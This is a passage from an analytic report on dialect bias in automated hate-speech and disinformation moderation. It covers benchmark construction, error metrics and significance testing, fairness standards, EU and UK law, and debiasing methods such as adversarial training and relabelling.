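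The cheapest method is to generate dialect text from labelled posts in a standard variety. Every variety then has the same content, so differences in subject cannot explain differences in error. The main risk is poor translation. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text for one benchmark and altered some of the rest. In LinguaSafe, another benchmark, the error rate of the Bengali translations fell from 71% to 12% after language models and people revised them. *EnDive* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite English in five dialects, with three sample translations for each. A language model can change vocabulary as well as grammar, but it may produce a caricature of the dialect.

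### Rewriting English by rule

The software behind DIA-HARM's 50 dialects uses fixed rules instead. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) bases its 189 rules on an atlas in which linguists record the grammatical features of different varieties of English. The software analyses a sentence's grammar to find where a rule could apply. It always applies the rule if the feature is obligatory in the target dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is neither obligatory nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. It never adds a feature that the atlas lists as absent from the dialect. One rule turns "Sharon has read the whole book" into "Sharon done read the whole book", where *done* marks a completed action.

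Of the 92 rules that enough native speakers had checked, 74 gave acceptable results more than 95% of the time. But speakers accepted only 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, for which the software has three times as many rules. Small error rates add up when a sentence has many changes. If each change is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a sentence with eight changes is completely right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

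The rules leave out much of what makes moderation difficult. They add no local slurs or irony, and a post about American politics keeps that subject when the software rewrites it in Jamaican English. The spellings are those that linguists use to record speech, which may not be how people type. Ziems and colleagues say they exclude creoles because creoles have their own vocabularies, although their list of dialects includes Singlish.

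Each rewritten text also keeps its original label, on the assumption that the meaning has not changed. This is reasonable for answering questions about a passage, the main task Ziems and colleagues studied, because the right answer stays the same. It is riskier for labels of offensiveness, because annotators in the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues found the same AAE tweets less offensive when they knew the dialect.

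Using software to rewrite standard English into a dialect can make a gap look too large. The question-answering model BERT scored 77.2% on standard English and 70.8% on software-generated Indian English, but 72.3% after Indian speakers had corrected the questions. The generated text therefore overstated the loss, at 6.4 points rather than about 4.9, probably because the software used more dialect features than some speakers do. Lucas and colleagues argue that their own results understate the gap, since real dialect also differs in vocabulary and style. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody can yet say which effect is larger for disinformation, because Lucas and colleagues know of no collection of disinformation that people wrote in their own non-standard dialects.

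### DIA-HARM's low score for authenticity

Lucas and colleagues also checked whether their rewritten texts contain genuine features of each dialect. A language model listed the changes in each text and compared them with the atlas. The resulting score is:

feature accuracy = changes that are valid in the target dialect ÷ all changes

The average score for human-written texts was 0.196, so the model accepted about one change in five. Scores ranged from 0.026 for White South African English to 0.458 for Nigerian English. For AI-written texts, Lucas and colleagues give an average of 0.101, but their figures for each dialect average about 0.19, so either the stated average or the dialect figures must be wrong.

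A low score is surprising, because Multi-VALUE is supposed to add only features that the atlas records for the dialect. The model that checked the changes may have failed to recognise valid ones. But some of the texts are plainly garbled. One in Newfoundland English contains "people are a-required for wear face coverings when they sees someone", and others are missing necessary prepositions. The rules may work less well on long news items than on the short questions and sentences that native speakers checked.

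The researchers' filters mostly checked that a text had changed and had kept its meaning, and 93.7% of texts passed. The researchers did not filter by feature accuracy, and about a third of the human-written texts that remained had no change that the model marked as valid.

A detector that fails on these texts may therefore be reacting to unusual English in general. Researchers could test this by making a similar number of random grammatical changes to the standard texts and seeing whether detectors fail as often. Without that test, DIA-HARM is good evidence that altered grammar can disrupt detectors, but weak evidence about which dialects they handle worst.

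### Labels and thresholds

Several people who use a variety should label each item of text in it. Auditors also need to publish how closely these people agreed, because some test sets are harder than others. Mustafa and Wu describe a contest in which the best system for Bodo, a language of north-east India with few digital resources, had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best English system. Annotators had also agreed much more about the Bodo posts (0.633, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the English ones (0.366), so the higher F1 may mean only that the Bodo posts were easier to judge.

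Comparing systems with native speakers, as Sabadin and colleagues did, helps distinguish a system's errors from flaws in the test. If people also do badly in a language, as they did in French, the test may be at fault.

The auditor should then apply the platform's threshold and keep it the same for every variety unless the platform varies it. The same threshold can produce different errors in different languages. In the eleven-language experiment, the toxicity classifier typically gave harmless cases a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged fewer harmless cases in French than in Portuguese (41.9% against 57.8%) but missed more than twice as much hate (54.3% against 24.6%). Its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so it could barely distinguish hateful cases from harmless ones in either language. Publishing the AUC alongside the error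 rates helps readers see whether errors come from a classifier that separates the two poorly or from a badly placed threshold.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose an auditor tests a system on 500 harmless and 500 harmful posts in each of two dialects:

| | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 100 (20%) | 20 (4%) | 88% | 0.88 |
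| Dialect B | 20 (4%) | 100 (20%) | 88% | 0.88 |

Average F1 here is the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts, a common measure that DIA-HARM also uses. Both summary scores are the same for the two dialects, even though speakers of dialect A have five times as many harmless posts removed as speakers of dialect B, who see five times as much abuse left up.

DIA-HARM found a similar pattern. RoBERTa's F1 was 97.1% after training on dialect items alone and 96.9% after training on dialect and standard items together, but its main error changed from flagging real dialect items as fake to missing fake ones.

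Some proposed measures of equality have the same weakness. *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026) suggests dividing a system's F1 in a language by its F1 in English, though it calls the result crude. For dialects A and B, this ratio would be 1, which would suggest perfect equality. The paper also suggests comparing languages by the share of harmful posts caught and the share of harmless posts flagged, and reporting whichever ratio is further from equality. That would give 0.2 for the two dialects, which shows the inequality but not which speakers face which error. A third proposal compares how often appeals succeed, but Mukherjee and Mathew warn that equal success rates can hide a problem if speakers of one language are less aware that they can appeal.

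Reporting false positives alone can make a model seem to work better in a language where it misses far more hate. Of the eleven languages, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged harmless cases least often in romanised Hindi (19.9%) and most often in Polish (31.1%), but it missed 77.1% of the hate in romanised Hindi and only 18.6% in Polish.

The keyword list shows this pattern most clearly. The more harmless cases it flagged in a language, the fewer hateful cases it missed, with a correlation of −0.91 across the eleven languages. Its errors depended mainly on how many of a language's words were on the list. The pattern does not hold for every system, since PolyGuard did badly on both kinds of error in Arabic.

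### How large a gap chance produces

The simplest measure of inequality is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. This gap will almost never be zero, even if a system treats every variety equally well. Suppose the true error rate is 10% everywhere and the auditor tests 100 cases per variety. The measured rates will vary around 10% with a standard deviation of:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

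With ten varieties, the highest and lowest of ten such rates will be about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. The expected gap is therefore about 9.2 points, which might look like one community at 6% and another at 15%. Sabadin and colleagues obtained the same figure by simulating 20,000 tests. Their table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, when all varieties have a true error rate of 10%:

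| Number of varieties | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The gap widens as more language varieties are compared, because there are more chances of an extreme result. It narrows slowly as cases are added, since halving it takes four times as many.

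#### The permutation test

A permutation test shows whether a measured gap is larger than chance would explain. The auditor pools the results for all varieties, each marked as correct or wrong, and randomly reassigns them so that every variety has as many cases as before. Any gap between varieties is now due to chance. After several thousand repetitions, the average of these gaps is the gap expected under equal treatment. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the measured gap, and a small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

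For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap between languages in the share of harmless cases flagged was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. The ranking that put romanised Hindi first and Polish last may therefore be due to chance. The gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles produced a gap that large.

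The expected gap is as large as 23.5 points because each language had only about 20 sentence patterns for implicit hate. A system tends to get either all or none of the cases built on one pattern right, so Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole patterns instead of single cases. This made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would have been if the cases were independent. Adding more sentences built on the same patterns would have barely improved the test's precision.

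The permutation test only checks whether a gap between languages could be due to chance. It does not show whether a system did worse in one language because the cases were harder, and in a small test even a serious gap can fall within the range expected from chance.

#### Why the usual bootstrap fails

Researchers often use the bootstrap to show how uncertain a measured gap in error rates between language varieties is. They draw cases at random from each variety's results, allowing the same case to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. If the method works, about 95% of ranges calculated this way should include the true gap.

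When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten varieties with no true gap between the highest and lowest error rates, the range they got by redrawing the cases never included zero. The measured gap cannot be negative, and in practice chance always makes it positive. When the true gap was 10 points, only 64% to 76% of the ranges included it, because the measured gap is already too large on average and redrawing the cases adds more random variation.

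One recommendation is to publish the measured gap in error rates next to the gap expected by chance, along with the error rate of the worst-served variety and an uncertainty range for that rate alone. If a system gets 20 of 100 cases wrong in that variety, the true rate probably lies between 13% and 29%. This range may be slightly pessimistic, because a variety can come last partly through bad luck. Testing that variety again on new cases would show how much of the result was luck.

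#### How many cases a test needs

If the error rate is 20% in one variety and 10% in all the others, a test with about 200 cases per variety will detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a 5-point difference equally often takes about 800 cases per variety. These numbers are roughly the same whether the test covers 5, 10 or 20 varieties.

Each error rate needs its own sample, because false positives can be measured only on harmless cases and misses only on harmful ones. For either rate, a test of ten varieties would need 4,000 cases (400 per variety) to detect a 10-point difference, and 16,000 (1,600 per variety) to detect a 5-point one. An experiment in eleven languages had only 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate per language, so it could detect only large differences in missed hate.

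Harmful posts are harder to collect than harmless ones because they are rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.16% of tweets on Nigerian Twitter were hateful. At that rate, an auditor would have to label about 125,000 random tweets to find 200 hateful ones. A practical test could use random posts to measure false positives and cases written by native speakers to measure misses. The miss rate would then apply only to the written cases, and the system could miss a larger or smaller share of real abuse.

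## What fair treatment would require, and what the law asks

An audit that finds more errors in one dialect than in another doesn't settle which errors a platform ought to equalise. Four standards of fairness are common, and an imperfect system can't meet all of them when speakers of one dialect post more harmful content than speakers of another.

### Four standards and why they conflict

| Standard | What has to be the same in every dialect |
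|---|---|
| Equal false-positive rates | The share of harmless posts that the system flags |
| Equal miss rates | The share of harmful posts that the system fails to flag |
| Equalised odds | Both of these rates |
| Equal precision | The share of flags that are correct, so that a flag means the same in every group |

Suppose two groups of speakers each write 1,000 posts, of which 20 are harmful in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

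| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 16 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 49 | 45 |
| All flags | 65 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 64% |

The system meets equalised odds, yet three out of four flags in group A are wrong, compared with about one in three in group B. The cause is the difference in how much harm each group posts:

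correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (harmful posts ÷ harmless posts) × (catch rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The last part is 16 for both groups (80% ÷ 5%). The part before it is about 0.02 for group A and 0.11 for group B. To raise group A's precision to 64% without missing more harm, the platform would have to cut its wrong flags from 49 to 9, a false-positive rate of 0.9%. It would then flag group B's harmless posts at more than five times the rate of group A's. For a system that catches any harm, the conflict disappears only if both groups post the same share of harmful content or the system never flags a harmless post.

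A well-known figure about Arabic shows how easy it is to confuse these measures. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Taken literally, this is a false-positive rate, which would mean Meta was deleting most ordinary Arabic posts. More probably, 77% of the deletions were mistakes, which is a precision of 23%. Group A has almost the same precision, with a false-positive rate of only 5%. Working out how much worse Meta treated Arabic speakers would require the other rates and the same figures for another language.

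All four standards also assume that the labels are right. Suppose annotators misread group B's dialect, and 40 of the 100 posts they labelled harmful are harmless. If the system flags 80% of those 40, it flags 77 of the group's 940 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 8.2% instead of 5%, and only 38% of its flags are correct. An auditor using the same labels would still report equalised odds. This could easily happen with AAE, since Sap and colleagues found that annotators judged the same tweets differently once they knew the dialect.

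Equal error rates do not guarantee good moderation. PolyGuard recognised implicit hate much better in English than in Arabic, and changing the threshold cannot close that gap. A platform could equalise the error rates by making its English decisions worse, but that would help nobody. A fairness target therefore needs to limit the error rates themselves as well as the gap between dialects.

### Who bears each error

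When software wrongly removes a harmless post without review, the author loses the post and may receive a strike against the account. Equal false-positive rates suit automatic removal best because they give everyone who follows the rules the same risk of wrongful removal. Equal precision, by contrast, would allow a platform to remove more of a person's harmless posts because other speakers of the same dialect post more abuse.

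A *minimum* precision is still sensible. EFF quotes the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards supported by civil society groups, which allow automated removal only when there is "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. A system that is wrong three times out of four, as in group A, would be very unlikely to meet that standard. A minimum can also lead to different treatment, because the platform might then have people check group A's posts while software alone removes group B's.

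If software only refers posts to a person and leaves them up in the meantime, a false positive mostly wastes reviewers' time. A harmful post that the software misses may never reach a reviewer, so equal miss rates matter more at this stage. Precision mainly affects staffing, because reviewers would read about four flagged posts from group A to find a harmful one, but fewer than two from group B.

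Referral to human reviewers protects authors only if the reviewers understand them. Suppose software flags 50 of 1,000 harmless posts in a standard variety and 50 of 1,000 in a dialect. If reviewers clear 90% of the flagged standard posts but only half of the dialect ones, the platform removes 5 harmless posts in the standard variety and 25 in the dialect. An audit of the software alone would find no difference. EFF recommends that automated systems help human moderators instead of replacing them. A platform that follows this advice should also measure errors after human review.

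Demotion, or showing a post to fewer people, does less damage than removal but is harder to notice. People who don't know a platform has demoted their post will not appeal, so the number of successful appeals will understate the errors. Equal false-positive rates are again the natural standard, but auditors would have to check a random sample of demoted posts rather than wait for complaints.

Harmful posts that moderation misses hurt the people they attack, who may not speak the author's dialect. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video of an AI-generated Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its text reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A platform could miss equal shares of harmful posts by English and Arabic speakers and still miss more hate against Jews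 than against other groups. Auditors who compare miss rates only by the author's dialect would not see this.

### Is a single rule for everyone already fair?

Some people would reject all four standards and say that a platform is fair if it applies the same rules to everyone. Company staff made a similar argument to Elswah and colleagues. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, explain the legal theory behind it, which distinguishes rules from what lawyers call standards. A 50 mph speed limit is a rule because it fixes in advance what drivers may do, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because it leaves the judgement to whoever enforces it. Rules are more predictable, and their supporters argue that they also treat people equally and consistently, whereas standards leave room for personal sympathies, dislikes and politics.

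These are advantages for dialect speakers. A moderator who is free to decide whether a post "sounds aggressive" may act on a stereotype about people who talk that way. A precise rule leaves less room for this.

The usual reply, which Keydar and colleagues also set out, is that rules can forbid too much or too little, and that treating different cases alike can be unjust. A ban on a slur applies equally to an attack and a friendly greeting. But a rule can allow for such differences without naming any group. "You may use a slur that targets your own group" applies to everyone, although a platform would need to know who is speaking to enforce it.

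Another reply is that a platform can have one written rule and still hold people to different limits in practice. If a speed camera adds 10 mph to the speed of every red car, drivers of red cars face a stricter limit than the posted one. A classifier that gives higher scores to harmless posts in one dialect has the same effect, and using the same threshold for everyone does not correct it. Supporters of a single rule could accept this and answer that the platform should fix the classifier, not set a more lenient threshold for that dialect. They might add that a more lenient threshold would attract abusive users who can imitate the dialect. So the two sides may largely agree on the aim, and the dispute is over what to do while the classifier remains faulty.

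Language models complicate the argument for rules. Keydar and colleagues trace how Facebook's written hate speech policy became more rule-like, at least until 2025. They argue that language models enforce such policies much more flexibly, by applying vast numbers of tiny rules fitted to particular contexts. They call this "rules by the millions" and warn that it escapes ordinary oversight. Their argument is conceptual and includes no error rates for dialects. But Törnberg showed with matched messages that language models can judge the same content more harshly when it is written in AAE. A platform that uses such a model cannot defend its results by pointing to its single written policy.

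### Checking for unfairness without profiling users

To compare error rates between dialects, a platform has to know which dialect each post is in. Few users state their dialect, so software has to guess it, and a guess about dialect is often also a guess about ethnicity. A user labelled as writing AAE is probably Black, and one labelled as writing Palestinian Arabic is probably Palestinian. A government could demand these records, or hackers could steal them. EU data protection law restricts the use of data that reveal ethnic origin for reasons like these. Users who already distrust a platform may also not believe that it wants the data only to treat them fairly. But without the data, a platform can't find out whether it removes harmless posts by Black or Palestinian users more often than those by other users.

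*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a human-rights analysis of moderation by language models, reports scholars' concern that sorting people by traits such as race can make socially constructed groups look fixed and natural. Dialect labels could do the same if platforms wrongly treated AAE as a synonym for "Black".

Wrong guesses also distort the results. Suppose that 10% of harmless posts are in a dialect, and that a platform wrongly flags 15% of these and 5% of the rest. Its software labels 80% of the dialect posts and 5% of the others as dialect. The false-positive rate would be 11.4% among posts labelled as dialect and 5.2% among the rest. The audit would therefore find a gap of about 6 percentage points when the true gap is 10. This assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to which posts the platform flags. If the software uses swear words as a clue to dialect, the measured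 gap may be too large instead.

Platforms can avoid the worst of the dilemma by labelling a sample of posts instead of labelling people. Native speakers could identify the dialect of each post, after which the platform would keep the error rates and delete the labels. But many dialects are rare on any one platform. If 1% of harmless posts are in a dialect, people would have to read about 40,000 of them to find 400 in that dialect. Sorting posts by software first would save most of this work but would again rely on guesses about dialect. Test cases written by paid volunteers need no data about users, though they can't fully replace real posts.

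Meta's 2024 routing system already guesses the dialect of Arabic posts. If the company has already labelled posts by dialect, privacy is a weak reason for not publishing error rates for each one, because totals for a whole dialect reveal nothing about any one user.

### The EU Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). Its strictest duties apply to platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

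Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to freedom of expression, to non-discrimination, and to privacy and personal data, so they cover both sides of the dilemma about inferring dialect. Platforms must consider how their moderation systems affect the risks and take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", a phrase that is not limited to official languages. A platform that knows it misreads Moroccan Arabic or Bavarian should therefore include these errors in its assessment if they are serious enough to be a systemic risk.

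Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the possible measures include changing moderation processes, giving them more resources, and testing and adapting algorithms. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not specify which of the four standards of fairness applies. A company could decide that hiring more reviewers is enough, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue the case.

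#### Accuracy reports leave out dialects

Article 15 also requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Small firms are exempt. Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms to report every six months and to give these indicators for "each official language of the Member States". The Council of the European Union text also requires them to report the number and linguistic expertise of the people who moderate content in each official language.

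The breakdown by language therefore covers only official languages. It includes Maltese, which descends from Arabic, but not Arabic itself or the creoles of Guadeloupe, Martinique and Réunion, although these islands are part of the EU. In *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, Haj Taleb calls the focus on official languages a structural blind spot and proposes amending the law.

A single error rate for each official language does not show the error rates for its dialects. If dialect speakers write only a small share of German posts, their error rate could be much higher than the overall rate without raising it much. Speakers of Moroccan or Palestinian Arabic would face the same problem if Arabic were added to the list of languages.

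The articles also do not require separate false-positive and miss rates. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has made the reports easier to compare by introducing common templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025.

Comparable figures may still be unreliable. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports more as public relations than as accountability, and regards the DSA's independent audits as one of its most important responses to that criticism. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the Act, so a company that had assessed the risk properly and taken reasonable measures could pass even if it made many more errors in a dialect than in the standard variety.

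#### Rights of users and researchers

Several other articles could help dialect speakers, though none of them mentions dialect:

| Article | What it requires | Limits for dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Platforms must apply their rules with due regard to users' fundamental rights, and very large ones must publish their terms in the official languages of the countries they serve | Users who read only another language may not understand the rules |
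| 17 | Platforms must give authors clear and specific reasons when they remove or demote a post | The author may learn which rule the post broke but not which word the system misread |
| 20 | Users can complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which platforms may not leave to software alone | "Appropriately qualified" need not mean that the staff know the dialect |
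| 40 | Very large platforms must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU | Researchers have to protect personal data and show that they need what they request |

Under Article 20, an author can challenge a removal, and a person who reported a post can challenge the decision to leave it up. Article 40 may be the best way to get error rates by dialect, because independent researchers could label a sample of posts under data protection rules without the company profiling its users. Their research has to concern risks in the EU, so a study of Arabic would have to start with Arabic speakers in Europe.

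### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk of children encountering content that is harmful to them. These assessments must consider who uses the service and how its algorithms affect the risk. A platform with many British users who write in Jamaican Creole or romanised Punjabi should therefore check whether it misses illegal threats in those languages.

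These assessments cover harmful content that stays up. Wrongful removal falls under a separate duty to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when choosing safety measures. Services in the Act's top category must also assess how those measures affect free expression and privacy. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand transparency reports from the larger services, but the Act itself does not require platforms to publish error rates for any language or dialect.

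### Human-rights standards

International human-rights law applies whether or not a language is official. Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to guarantee rights without distinction of any kind, such as race, language or social origin. The list ends with "other status", which could cover dialect even if a court did not regard a dialect as a separate language. The covenant binds states, not companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the principles themselves.

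Under the definition Wisniak applies, a practice can discriminate without hostile intent if it is "neutral on its face but hits disproportionately at particular groups" and has no objective justification. A single threshold that removes three times as many harmless posts in one dialect as in another could fit this definition. Wisniak goes further and concludes that the bias in language models is already so clear that no difference in treatment they cause can be reasonable or objective.

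That conclusion seems too broad. Much of Wisniak's evidence concerns stereotypes in text and images, not moderation errors, and Wisniak accepts that language models may do better than existing systems. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% in the standard variety and from 30% to 20% in a dialect. Dialect speakers used to face one and a half times as many errors as others and now face twice as many, but they are still better off. Whether the remaining gap is justified would depend on what else the platform could have done at a reasonable cost. A more useful minimum is that no group should end up worse off than if the system had not been used, a risk the US standards agency NIST raises in a warning Wisniak quotes. A platform can check this by comparing the new model with the one it replaces, separately for each dialect.

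Wisniak is more persuasive about who makes these decisions. To remove bias from a model, a company first has to define the bias and the groups it affects in every language and country, which nobody expects platforms to manage. A company that tries anyway decides what counts as discrimination without giving the people affected a say.

#### The Oversight Board's 2026 consultation

Platforms may soon get more specific guidance. On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on how platforms can use large language models (LLMs) without violating human rights. The Board invited public comments on six subjects:

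- how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design large systems, including how they route posts and when they pass them to people
- how to let models use context without bias or invented facts
- how models perform in languages with little data, and on images, audio and video
- how to explain decisions to users and handle their appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

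The resulting report is meant to guide all companies, not just Meta. The Oversight Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system. This could let it examine error rates that outsiders have never seen, but other researchers may not be able to check its conclusions. In March, the Board's co-chairs urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. In the same statement, the Board worried that language models would determine what people may say without necessarily having human rights at their core.

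The consultation does not mention dialects. Its question about low-resource languages could cover Nigerian Pidgin or Quechua, but is unlikely to cover a dialect of English such as AAE.

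## Ways to reduce the errors and what each costs

The easiest way to stop a classifier from wrongly flagging posts in a dialect is to make it flag fewer of them, but this also leaves more abuse up. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat a fix for false positives as unfinished until they have measured its effect on missed harm, and vice versa. Most studies of remedies report only one of the two errors, or a single score that combines them.

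### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

An early idea was to stop a classifier from treating AAE as a sign of abuse even when its training labels encourage it to. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system have opposing goals. In their system, an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses the same numbers to predict whether it is in AAE. Training has three steps:

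1. The encoder and classifier train together on labelled tweets in the usual way. The numbers now contain whatever helps to match the labels, including signs of dialect.
2. The adversary trains to recognise AAE from the numbers.
3. The encoder and classifier train again. This time the encoder also has to produce numbers that push the adversary's estimate towards 50%, which is a pure guess.

Steps 2 and 3 then alternate for ten rounds. In step 3, training minimises this sum:

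0.05 × (error in predicting abuse) + 0.95 × (penalty for an adversary's estimate far from 50%)

Xia and colleagues trained one system on Founta's dataset and another on Davidson's. They tested each on the AAE tweets in its own dataset that annotators had considered harmless, and on AAE tweets from Blodgett's collection, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table gives the false-positive rates for "abusive" (Founta) or "offensive" (Davidson):

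| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta, AAE only | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Davidson, AAE only | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method lowered the false positive rate by two to three percentage points with Founta's data and raised it with Davidson's. The largest increase means little because it amounts to about two tweets. Annotators had marked 97% of the African American English tweets in Davidson's test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones.

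Overall accuracy fell by about one point on both datasets, but Xia and colleagues do not report how much abuse in AAE the new classifiers missed. The encoder never hid the dialect completely, and the adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten points. When training continued beyond that, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse, evidently because detecting abuse and identifying dialect depend on some of the same words.

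In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried simpler methods on a more capable type of classifier. They too found that success depended heavily on how researchers built the training data.

### Correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic methods with changing the training labels. An ordinary classifier trained on Founta's data flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. One method trained the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model that was given only each tweet's probable dialect, so that the classifier would learn to use other clues. This lowered the rate only to 16.1%. The most successful automatic method, which trained the classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest to classify, lowered it to 13.7%.

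To relabel the tweets, the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite those in AAE in the English typical of white users, guided by four sample translations. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the corrected data flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets.

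Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than automatic debiasing, although on this measure it beat the best automatic method by only one point. Tweets by people who had stated their race support this conclusion better. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users, a gap of 5.4 points. Training on the hardest tweets left the gap at 5.3 points, while relabelling reduced it to 3.7.

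The relabelling could only turn toxic labels into harmless ones, so it may have taught the classifier to miss real abuse. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels, they disagreed with 16%. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels would be wrong. The rewriting can also delete the word in dispute, as when GPT-3 replaced the n-word with "guy". The researchers do not report a miss rate for African American English and warn against using the method in practice.

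Recent work on automatic debiasing has mostly moved from dialect to bias between identity groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that debiasing reduced racial bias in 50% of cases on one dataset and 33% on another, so these methods are still unreliable even for that problem.

### Labels from people who know the variety

Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label tweets instead of relying on GPT-3. The strongest evidence for using local annotators comes from Nigeria, where Tonneau and colleagues found that Nigerian training examples worked far better than American ones. But the posts and the annotators both differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the annotators.

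For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 items about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each item. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of items, and outsiders more often found them toxic. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but posts about Asians as less toxic. Using members' labels would therefore reduce false positives for some groups and missed harm for others.

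The effect on a classifier was smaller. A model trained on members' labels classified 75.2% of test items correctly, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on both. The gap between the first two is about 19 of the 669 test items, and the test counted members' labels as correct, which favours a model trained on them. The posts were machine-written and about the groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether dialect speakers label their own dialect better.

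Labels like these are cheap for a large company. Suvarna and colleagues paid at least $16 an hour, and annotators spent 25 to 28 minutes on the task, or roughly $6,000 in total wages if each took part once. The cost would be higher for a small creole whose speakers are hard to find through a commercial recruitment service. Members of a group also disagree, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs, so a platform needs several annotators per post and a rule for handling split judgments.

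Telling existing annotators which dialect a tweet is in costs even less. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, this lowered the share of AAE tweets that annotators considered offensive, but nobody checked whether they also began to excuse real abuse. The same information does not seem to help when language models do the labelling.

### A moderator built in Singapore

Singapore's GovTech has combined local data with a very small classifier. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes this classifier, the successor to GovTech's Singlish classifier LionGuard. The Singapore government uses it to screen text in its own services, including users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies.

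The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums and Reddit groups. Most of the rest come from public English datasets, and about 2,100 are local comments that a language model rewrote as requests to a chatbot. Three language models labelled every text. The team chose them from six candidates because their labels agreed best with those of six human annotators, and it discarded any text on which the three disagreed.

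LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI embedding model that converts each text into 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, to some extent even across languages. The team left this model unchanged and trained only a small classifier that takes the numbers as input. Retraining the classifier takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, further training of Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, took 16 hours on a specialised chip. The resulting model had an F1 of 89.8% on Singlish, compared with 85.8% for the small classifier.

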